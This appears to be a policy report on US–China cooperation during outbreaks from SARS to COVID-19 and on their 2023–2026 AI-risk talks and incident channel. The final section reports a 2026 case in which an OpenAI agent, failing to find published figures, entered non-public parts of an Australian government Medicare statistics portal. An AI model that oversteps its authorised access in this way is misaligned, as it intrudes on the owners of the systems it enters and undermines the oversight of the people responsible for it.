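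Under the sample rule, aid raises C, the penalty for refusing. Indonesia risked little more than bad publicity in 2007, but a country that depends on American money for HIV treatment could lose far more. The agreements offer little in return for the samples themselves. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that opposes the deals, reviewed seven signed agreements and found weak terms on benefits and wide freedom for the US government to pass samples to companies. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025), from a think tank of developing countries, notes that the draft terms do not forbid sharing with WHO but give the United States priority.

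Zimbabwe and Ghana left the negotiations because of concerns about data and specimens, and Kenya's agreement stalled in court over data privacy, according to the Center for Global Development. The deals may still bring Washington samples faster than the unfinished annex would. But they work only with countries that need American aid, so they offer no way to get samples of a new flu virus from China.

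### China's position and the bilateral track

China stayed in WHO. In the annex talks it belongs to the Group for Equity, alongside India, Indonesia, Brazil and about thirty others. China's interests differ from those of most members because it is both a likely source of new pathogens and a large vaccine manufacturer, so its companies could owe the 20 percent. But the group's emphasis on sovereignty over pathogens fits China's biosecurity law.

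In May 2025 China's vice premier, Liu Guozhong, pledged $500 million to WHO over five years. Even if it is all new money, it comes to $100 million a year, about 15 percent of the $681 million the United States used to give. China could gain influence at WHO for much less than the United States had been paying, but its pledge could not fill the gap in WHO's budget.

Direct cooperation between the two governments on health had been shrinking for years, and Biden and Xi left pandemics out of the consultations they agreed to in November 2023. The 1979 science agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On December 13, 2024, the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research, excluded critical and emerging technologies, and added terms on researchers' safety and data exchange.

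Joint virus research is still possible within these limits, and a complete lapse would have been worse. But the agreement does not fund projects or return American epidemiologists to Beijing. The emergency channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is for AI incidents.

### H5N1 in American cattle

In 2024 the United States was the country with a dangerous virus, and other countries wanted its data. On March 25 the US Department of Agriculture announced that H5N1 bird flu had infected dairy cows in Texas and Kansas. Genetic studies later suggested that the virus had passed from birds to cattle around the end of 2023, so it had probably spread unnoticed for months.

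American health officials acted quickly once a person was infected. US CDC confirmed a Texas dairy worker's infection on March 30, the United States notified WHO on April 1, and CDC published the virus's sequence within days. The agriculture department was slower and less open. On April 21 it released raw genetic data from more than 200 samples but left out where and exactly when each was taken. Scientists in the United States and abroad complained that they could not track the virus's spread between farms without those details.

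Dairy farmers had little reason to look for the virus. A positive test could cost them sales and restrict the movement of their herds. Most infected cows recovered, and health officials generally could not test animals without the owner's consent. In the reporting rule, L was large for the farmer and p was small. Testing was largely voluntary until late April, when the agriculture department required it for milking cows before they crossed state lines.

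Milk tests showed that the H5N1 bird flu outbreak in US dairy cattle was much larger than the number of reported herds suggested. The Food and Drug Administration found fragments of the virus in about one in five samples of shop-bought milk, and university scientists found them too. Pasteurization had killed the virus. The agriculture department did not order nationwide testing of raw milk until December 2024. By early 2025 the United States had counted about 70 human infections, mostly among farm workers, and one death, with no known spread between people.

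The split between agencies resembles the one in China two decades earlier, when the health ministry reported human H5N1 cases while the agriculture ministry held back samples from birds. In both countries the agency that dealt with farmers was slower to share, so secrecy under one-party rule cannot be the whole explanation. But American scientists could buy milk, test it and publish what they found, whereas in January 2020 Chinese authorities ordered laboratories not to publish on the new coronavirus.

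## When outbreaks produced joint action and when they did not

Writers disagree about whether the rival powers cooperated in these outbreaks. Caixin Global's *Ten Reasons the US and China Should Cooperate Now* (2021) says the two countries worked together on virtually every global health crisis of the past half century. World Politics Review's *History Foretold the Halting Global Response to COVID-19* says great-power tensions hampered the response to each earlier pandemic. Both are partly right, because joint programs often continued while one government held back what the other most needed. The table therefore records whether the two sides had a joint program, what they shared and how fast they shared it.

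| Outbreak | Where it began | Relations at the time | Working contacts beforehand | Did blame come before help? | What they shared, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign, 1958–1980 | Already widespread in poorer countries | Cold War rivalry | Few, but both belonged to WHO | No | Vaccine, specimens and staff, over two decades |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Soviet Union | Worsening | Smallpox specialists | Yes, from 1980 | A false account; outside scientists got in after 13 years |
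| SARS, 2002–2003 | China | Good | Some, mainly on flu | No | First report to WHO 87 days after the first known patient fell ill; a realistic figure for Beijing after 155 |
| H5N1, 2004–2007 | Southern China, then Southeast Asia | Good | Strong and growing | No, though each side blamed the other for delays | Human cases promptly; some bird samples after 17 months |
| H7N9, 2013 | China | Workable | Strong | No | Sequences on the day of notification; first virus in Atlanta 11 days later |
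| H7N9, 2017–2018 | China | Worsening | Strong | Complaints about samples, not about the outbreak | Sequences throughout; samples missing for more than a year, according to US officials |
| Ebola, 2014–2015 | West Africa | Workable, with growing distrust | Strong | No | Staff, supplies and joint training, within months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | China | Cordial between presidents in January, otherwise poor | Much reduced | Washington offered help first, but blame came before any large exchange | Cluster within days; sequence after two weeks; no samples in January |

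Where an outbreak began predicts fairly well whether it led to joint action. Smallpox and Ebola were spreading in third countries, and both led to sustained joint work, probably because neither power had an outbreak of its own to report. Of the six outbreaks that began in China or the Soviet Union, only H7N9 in 2013 and the last phase of SARS led to anything similar.

The location of an outbreak cannot explain why China shared H7N9 viruses in 2013 but not in 2017, or why it became more open about SARS in April 2003 after months of concealment. These two contrasts are the best tests of the four explanations because so much else stayed the same.

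### A shared danger

In *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19*, the political scientist Joshua Busby compares pandemic control to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, so each will cooperate if they trust the other to do the same. A dangerous outbreak should therefore bring rivals together, and Busby finds their failure to cooperate on COVID-19 "somewhat puzzling." CSIS's *U.S.-China Health Cooperation* similarly describes the pandemic as a critical opportunity for the two countries to work together.

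H7N9 in 2013 fits this explanation best. The virus was new to humans, and 21 of the first 104 confirmed patients had died by late April. China confirmed many more human infections in four weeks than it had reported for H5N1 in ten years (WHO 2013). China sent samples of the virus abroad and asked the United States directly for help, and a US CDC team went to join the investigation (CDC 2013).

Cooperation did not consistently increase with danger. COVID-19 is the strongest counterexample, because it was the most dangerous outbreak and produced the least cooperation. H7N9 is another, since its fifth wave had more than five times as many reported infections as its first, yet American laboratories had more difficulty getting samples.

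The stag hunt itself suggests why a greater danger may not help. Suppose that a government gets 3 by acting alone and 4 if both cooperate, but 0 if it cooperates and the other does not. If q is the chance that the other side cooperates, cooperation pays when

4q > 3, so q > 0.75.

Now suppose that a much worse outbreak raises the gain from joint action to 6. If nothing else changed, q would have to exceed only 0.5. But a worse outbreak also increases the harm to a government that opens its records to a rival who then uses them against it. If that payoff falls from 0 to −6, cooperation pays when

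6q − 6(1 − q) > 3, so q > 0.75.

As these illustrative numbers show, a greater danger does not necessarily reduce how much trust cooperation requires. After March 2020, each government had good reason to expect the other to use any admission against it.

### The state of the relationship

Feigenbaum (2020), at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in *U.S.-China Coordination Missing in Action on Coronavirus* that the two countries had coordinated in past crises despite their rivalry but were now "tipping into enmity." Good Authority's *Why China and the U.S. can't cooperate to fight coronavirus* lists what they achieved while distrust was already growing: a joint clean-energy research center in 2009, a climate agreement in 2014 and a deal on cyber trust in 2015. On this view, rivalry does little harm to cooperation until it passes some threshold. A commentary on China-US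 Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, blames Washington for pushing the rivalry past that threshold by treating China as a strategic rival and promoting decoupling.

Realists hold that states put their own power and security first, so they expect less cooperation from shared danger. The historian Hal Brands recalls that people hoped common threats would unite the great powers after the September 11 attacks and again after the 2008–2009 financial crisis. According to a 2020 commentary in The Japan Times, a realist case can be made for China's concealment of COVID-19, but narrowly pursuing short-term gains is self-defeating against a problem that crosses borders.

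This explanation fits COVID-19 from March 2020 onward best and smallpox worst. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more dangerous to each other than the United States and China were in 2020, yet both supplied the smallpox vaccination campaign for years.

US–China relations worsened too late to explain the missing H7N9 samples. *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported scientists' fears that the trade dispute would slow exchanges of medical supplies and information. But *Persistence, persuasion pays off with critical global health security story*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, dates Washington's proposed tariffs on Chinese vaccines and medical devices to April 2018, 14 months after American officials had complained publicly about missing samples.

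Bad relations can also result from an outbreak. Majalla's *The Center Cannot Hold* argues that great-power competition and transnational threats make each other worse. In January 2020, China left American offers to send experts unanswered even though the two presidents were praising each other. The worst hostility came later, so it cannot explain China's silence in the first weeks, although the longer decline in relations since 2017 might.

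### Contacts and institutions

Seligsohn and Bouey both stress what the two countries had built beforehand, but they mean different things by it. Seligsohn emphasizes WHO, because it could ask questions that would have sounded like accusations if Washington had asked them. She argues that building up laboratories seldom offends a government, while investigating an outbreak raises many more concerns about sovereignty. During SARS, WHO also issued travel warnings for many countries, so China could not argue that it was being singled out.

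SARS fits Seligsohn's argument well, because China accepted American specialists through WHO. H7N9 in 2013 fits it less well. A WHO mission did visit, but China itself asked the US CDC team to help investigate the outbreak there. Seligsohn also notes that the American and Chinese teams in West Africa had little to do with WHO. WHO therefore seems to help most when the host government is reluctant.

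Bouey emphasizes the capacity China built after SARS. She puts the delay over COVID-19 at three weeks, compared with four months for SARS. She attributes the remaining delay to the weakness of China CDC, which had 2,120 full-time employees in 2016, while US CDC had 11,195.

Ebola is the strongest evidence that professional contacts help produce joint action, because scientists who had already worked together in China trained local staff in Sierra Leone. H7N9 in 2017–2018 is the weakest, because China CDC could not release the samples itself, however friendly its staff were. This fits Bouey's point that the agency is weak.

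Contacts also partly result from earlier outbreaks. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) quotes Bouey's testimony that closer collaboration was "an important result of the SARS response." The two governments expanded their joint work after SARS because the outbreak had ended well for their relationship, so earlier goodwill may explain some of what looks like the effect of contacts.

### Leaders' interests at home

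Yanzhong Huang attributes the SARS concealment to Chinese officials answering to their superiors rather than to the public, which gave them reason to keep bad news from the level above. Think Global Health made a similar argument about both governments when Biden and Xi left pandemics out of their 2023 agreement.

SARS fits this explanation best. China's relations with Washington and its contacts with the US CDC hardly changed between February and late April 2003. The danger grew, but Chinese officials were still hiding cases weeks after the disease had spread abroad. China's leaders changed course only when Jiang Yanyong's disclosure and WHO's travel warning had made concealment more damaging to them than openness.

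Domestic politics explains the H7N9 case of 2017–2018 least well, at least if the term means the calculations of top leaders. Nobody has shown that a Chinese leader gained anything by withholding the samples. The commerce department's say over shipments is also a domestic cause, but it has to do with which office could approve an export rather than what was popular or safe for the leadership.

COVID-19 shows that a government may not share information abroad even when its leaders make an outbreak a priority. After Xi made the epidemic a priority on January 20, 2020, the government sent about 9,000 epidemiologists to Hubei and, by Seligsohn's count, punished more than 300 people in the province. On January 28, WHO was still asking for virus samples.

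This explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome, more so than the others, because it is easy to find an interest that would explain a government's decision after the fact. A fair test needs evidence of leaders' interests from before the decision. There is some for SARS, since Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had just taken office and had not caused the cover-up, but very little for most of the other cases.

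SARS and H7N9 suggest that joint action depended more on conditions inside the Chinese government than on the size of the threat or the state of US–China relations. It mattered whether top leaders wanted disclosure and whether the officials in charge of the information or samples could release them. Once both conditions were met, contacts with American agencies helped the two sides start work quickly.

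### Do penalties delay reports?

Statistical studies cover many more countries than the table, but most measure something slightly different from delay. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) examines which governments began to report more after the 2005 reform of the International Health Regulations, which let WHO publish news of an outbreak without the government's consent. Ge's model predicts that governments on poor terms with the major Western powers would increase their reporting most. They can expect severe travel bans and little help if they report, so they stay silent until WHO can expose them anyway.

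Ge collected 2,874 outbreak notices from WHO's website and counted them by year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. The measure of isolation is the distance between a country's voting record in the UN General Assembly and that of the United States. In simplified form, the model is

log(1 + notices) = β₁ × isolation + β₂ × isolation × (after reform) + controls.

The coefficient β₂ measures how much more the reform changed reporting by isolated countries than by others. It ranges from 0.073 to 0.325, depending on the controls. For each extra point of isolation, (1 + notices) grew by 8 to 38 percent more after the reform. For a country with one notice a year, about the average, that means 0.15 to 0.77 more notices a year.

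The wide range of estimates is a reason for caution, because the larger ones appear only when the model gives each country its own trend over time. Isolation from China or Russia had no such effect, which suggests that governments mainly feared bans by the United States and its allies. Ge also found that during COVID-19, politically distant countries imposed stricter travel bans on each other, while geographic distance and economic ties mattered little.

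Ge's study supports part of the relationship explanation, since a government on bad terms with Washington has more to fear from reporting. But WHO writes the notices, so an increase could mean WHO became bolder. The result holds when Ge removes notices that give no sign of the government's cooperation, which makes this explanation less likely. Ge also counts notices rather than measuring how long reporting took, so the study does not show that anyone reported sooner.

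The African meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of penalties. Across its 1,080 yearly observations of meningitis reporting, the Saudi vaccination rules seemed to discourage reports almost as much as WHO's cheap vaccine encouraged them.

With measles reports as the comparison, the fall in reporting under the Saudi rules shrinks from 5 to 3.4 percentage points a year and is only weakly significant, while the rise under the vaccine scheme grows slightly, from 6.2 to 6.6 points, and stays highly significant. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it. The fall was larger in countries with Muslim populations, which send pilgrims to Mecca, as we would expect if the penalty on pilgrims discouraged reporting, but the data include very few countries without Muslims.

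Two other studies measure delays in reporting outbreaks. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* attributes them partly to unwillingness to report. The other, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, compares when WHO and the email list ProMED published reports. It links the gap between them to civil liberties and human development, and finds that the gap narrowed with the 2005 Regulations. But it used development data from a single year and could not separate the effect of political openness from that of better communications.

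Together, the studies make it likely that expected penalties delay or suppress some reports, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how many days the delay lasts. They also concern the first report of an outbreak, so they provide little evidence about the H5N1 and H7N9 disputes, in which China had already reported the disease and the argument was over samples.

### How one disputed coding changes the result

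The comparison table rests on disputable judgments, and reducing it to yes and no shows their effect. Here "joint action" means that the side asking for help, data or samples promptly got most of what it needed. SARS has two rows because China's conduct changed on April 20, 2003.

| Case | Serious danger to both | Good relations | Strong contacts | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No | No | No | Yes |
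| Sverdlovsk | No | No | No | No |
| SARS, before April 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SARS, after April 20 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| H5N1 samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| H7N9, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H7N9, 2017–2018 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ebola | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | No | No |

An explanation matches a case if its column agrees with the last column. Good relations match six of the nine cases, strong contacts match five, and serious danger matches three. Leaders' interests have no column because nobody could fill it in without looking at the outcome first.

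The row for H7N9 in 2017–2018 is disputed. If the US CDC spokesperson who told Fleishman that the agency had received most of the samples was right, the last cell becomes "Yes." Strong contacts then match the outcome in six cases, good relations in five and serious danger in four, so contacts overtake relations. The contrast between the two H7N9 periods, the most useful one in the record, also disappears.

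The first coding is better supported. The China Project's *China does not want America to get its shots* notes that the National Security Council and WHO both confirmed that US CDC was still waiting for several samples. Even so, a ranking that depends on one cell is weak, and several other cells are also open to argument. For example, judging relations in January 2020 by the presidents' warm words would change the COVID-19 row and tie relations with contacts at five.

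Several causes changed between the two H7N9 periods, so comparing the periods cannot fully separate the effects of those causes, even with more careful coding.

Some exchanges became public only through leaks or released records, including Gao's private warning to Redfield and the early genome sent to GenBank. Others may have left no public trace, so the record may understate how much the two countries cooperated.

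Successful concealment biases the record in the other direction. The table includes only outbreaks that a government reported or outsiders found, so it would omit any that a government hid completely.

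## US–China talks on AI risk, 2023–2026

The United States and China began talking about AI risk in 2023, when their cooperation on health was already shrinking. By December 2026 they had announced government talks on AI three times, issued matching statements about nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not publicly explained how it would work.

### One session in two years

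On November 1, 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. They warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose. China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

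Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The first session, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, took another six months to arrange and lasted one day.

The American delegation in Geneva included technical experts and wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese delegation, led by diplomats, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, especially export controls on the most advanced chips, and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not announce another session. American and Chinese flu specialists had worked well together partly because they did the same job, but the delegations in Geneva had come to discuss different things.

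On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva session with producing this agreement. That may give the session too much credit, since the presidents and their advisers could have agreed on one sentence through other channels. The agreement was still an achievement, because China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

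The commitment also required little of either government. The United States had declared the same policy in 2022, and neither government had to show the other anything about its nuclear systems. The smallpox campaign had also required little disclosure from the rivals involved. An alert about an AI incident would be more like a report of an outbreak at home, because the government would be admitting that something had gone wrong.

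After Lima the talks stopped. The two governments did not hold another formal session on AI risk until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

### The Beijing agreement and a slow summer

In spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, caused concern because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, cited the model as a sign of how fast AI was advancing and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective AI governance.

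Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's foreign ministry announced afterward that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said they would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

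Neither government wants terrorists to have such a model, but rules against proliferation could restrict China's industry more than America's, because many of the strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies. Around the time of the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned against using AI security to justify treating open-source models and cloud services as threats. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would check their brakes before setting off.

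The two governments also gave different accounts of the summit as a whole. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared them for the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine of "strategic stability". The AI dialogue suited both governments because Bessent could count it as a result and Chinese officials could present it as part of a lasting relationship between two equal powers.

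Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. Stan (2026) reported on September 19, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the two sides had signed nothing on AI since May and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

### September 2026: an alert system and two texts

In early September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Semafor). Less than two weeks later, at talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit, he focused on creating a channel for AI alerts (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two positions are compatible, since a government can try to win the AI race and still want to be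 told about AI accidents.

Scholars in China had suggested something similar in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS listed communication mechanisms for AI incidents among the narrow subjects on which the two countries could work together, and Cai proposed mechanisms for incident reporting and early warning. These scholars did not speak for their government, but Bessent's idea was already familiar in Beijing.

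The weekend meetings were the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at these meetings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was evidently not counting the Geneva talks. AI risk was now one item in talks that also covered tariffs, a board of trade and a board of investment. These officials have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked, but they are also used to trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

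Xi's state visit to the United States ran from September 23 to 25. In the Oval Office, Xi said AI should stay under human control, and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the meeting, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could accept an incident channel, because it places no limit on what an American company may build.

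Late on September 25, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The table compares their statements on AI, using the American wording as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

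| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
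| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The main difference is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry did not use it in its list.

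The name could matter in an emergency. The White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, but researchers usually reserve the word for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude most AI incidents so far. An official who took the name literally might decide that an attack with an ordinary model did not qualify for the channel. The Chinese wording avoids this problem, and a one-sentence definition would fix the American wording.

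AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, between joint police work against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. The ministry added separately that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI incident involving armed forces might therefore fall under either the AI item or the military memorandum, and neither government has explained which one its officials should use.

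China also made clear that it did not want the dialogue to replace wider talks. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Chinese delegation had said the same in Geneva. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss AI rules for the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

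### What is public about the channel

In September, the two governments published only enough about the channel to fill one sentence. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent added that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were still setting it up.

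| Question | What the governments have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Warnings of AI incidents | Whether one side may use it to ask about an incident it suspects in the other country |
| What is the threshold? | "Serious" incidents, in Bessent's words | Which incidents are serious, and who decides |
| How fast must a warning be? | "Promptly", in the Russian outlet's summary of Bessent | Any deadline, or whether warning is a duty at all |
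| Who staffs it? | Neither government named an office in its summit text | Who answers, and whether that person has technical training |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, help or keep the warning confidential |

The International Health Regulations specify which outbreaks governments must report, the deadline for reporting them and the office responsible. Governments have broken these rules, but other countries could show that they had. The AI channel between the United States and China has no public standard for its use, so nobody could show that either country had misused it.

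Berkowitz writes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". When the American and Soviet governments set up that line in 1963, they did not define an emergency either, but they published a memorandum describing the cable and radio circuits, and each promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Washington and Beijing may have settled such matters in private, but the companies that run the AI systems would still need to know what their governments expect them to report.

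### Chip restrictions and "minimum guardrails"

In the November 10 speech, Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Exchanging test methods would be a larger step than setting up a channel, and would resemble the training and shared standards through which the two countries' flu laboratories learned each other's work.

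Six days later the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the best one China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China had ordered few of them, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

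Trump and Xi met on November 19 at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said that day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

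Some outlets nevertheless reported an agreement, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase seems to come from an interview with NBC News in which Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails were a positive thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what he meant by minimal, he replied that they had not gotten into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper story based on Reuters. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives prominence to a different agreement, to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Without an official text that lists the guardrails, "minimum guardrails" is best read as Trump's description of a shared attitude.

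Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Either version covers more than the understanding reached in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in their official accounts in 2024, whereas the details of the new understanding come from Bessent's interview. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

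It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue session they had promised for November. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent was still describing the dialogue as something the two countries were establishing. After Shenzhen he spoke about what the presidents had agreed, not about a dialogue session. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised session. Officials may also have met quietly, since China's commerce ministry did not announce the September session until several days after it. If a November session took place, its results were not public by early December.

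### Are the talks worth having?

Supporters of the talks mostly claim modest benefits. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xiao calls a sweeping US–China agreement on AI unrealistic and prefers to focus on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk. She is particularly concerned that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

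That is a good argument for a channel because it doesn't depend on friendship. A government whose system has gone wrong has a strong reason to tell a rival that might otherwise retaliate. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. An American official might misjudge whether the Chinese government, a criminal or a faulty program was behind such an attack, and a Chinese official who knew the answer could help.

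Supporters can also point to Lima, where the two countries made a commitment on nuclear weapons six months after one unproductive session in Geneva. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, wants to extend that commitment to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed rules for assessing risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks the two countries need to agree on which uses to prohibit. Their governments would have to meet to work that out.

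Skeptics fear that China will demand concessions in return for the meetings. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, advised the administration to treat the visit as a "maintenance check" on earlier commitments and to avoid strategic concessions. That advice concerned the whole summit, but it also applies to AI. China wants advanced chips. It brought up export controls at the only formal session under Biden, and its officials now discuss AI risk and trade in the same negotiations. An administration that has promised voters a successful dialogue may be tempted to loosen the controls to keep the talks going.

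China has also stopped talks to gain leverage. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change and drugs. It could suspend the AI dialogue too, perhaps when American officials most wanted information. Skeptics can add that the United States has more to lose from sharing test methods, because its companies have the strongest models and know more about how to find dangerous abilities in them.

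Cai's conditions for cooperation partly confirm the skeptics' fears. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and test methods as equals, and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance rules that the United States wrote alone. This demand is reasonable for a country with its own AI industry, but it also means that, for some Chinese participants, any discussion of safety includes a dispute over American restrictions.

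So far, events have not borne out the fear that the United States would make concessions for the talks. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the military understanding. Neither government's September text on AI mentions chips. The United States has therefore given up little for the dialogue, but it has also gained little from it, and China may see no reason to trade anything valuable for a channel that does not yet work.

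The talks also depend heavily on good relations between the two presidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain those relations. The first weeks of COVID-19 showed that friendly words between presidents do not guarantee openness in an emergency. Good relations between leaders can start a dialogue, but the officials who would have to send an alert need permission to do so during a crisis.

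Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If the United States eases its chip controls at the summit in return for progress on AI, the skeptics will have the evidence they now lack.

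## How an AI incident differs from an outbreak

Officials designing an AI incident channel can borrow from the rules for reporting disease, but AI incidents differ from outbreaks in ways that affect whether anyone sends a warning. Most of these differences make a warning less likely, though a few make it easier to send one. A 2026 Australian case shows several of them, although it involved an American company and a friendly government.

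### The Medicare case

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, OpenAI gave a routine research question to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The question was how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It struggled to find the published figures, then entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

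OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). The Australian government said the portal is separate from the systems that handle claims and payments.

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age reviewed them for *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the main source for the timeline below.

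| Date in Canberra | Who learned of the access | How | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Nobody | The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team | A review of billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | An email from OpenAI, sent the day before | 84 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Notification nine days after OpenAI's email | 92 |
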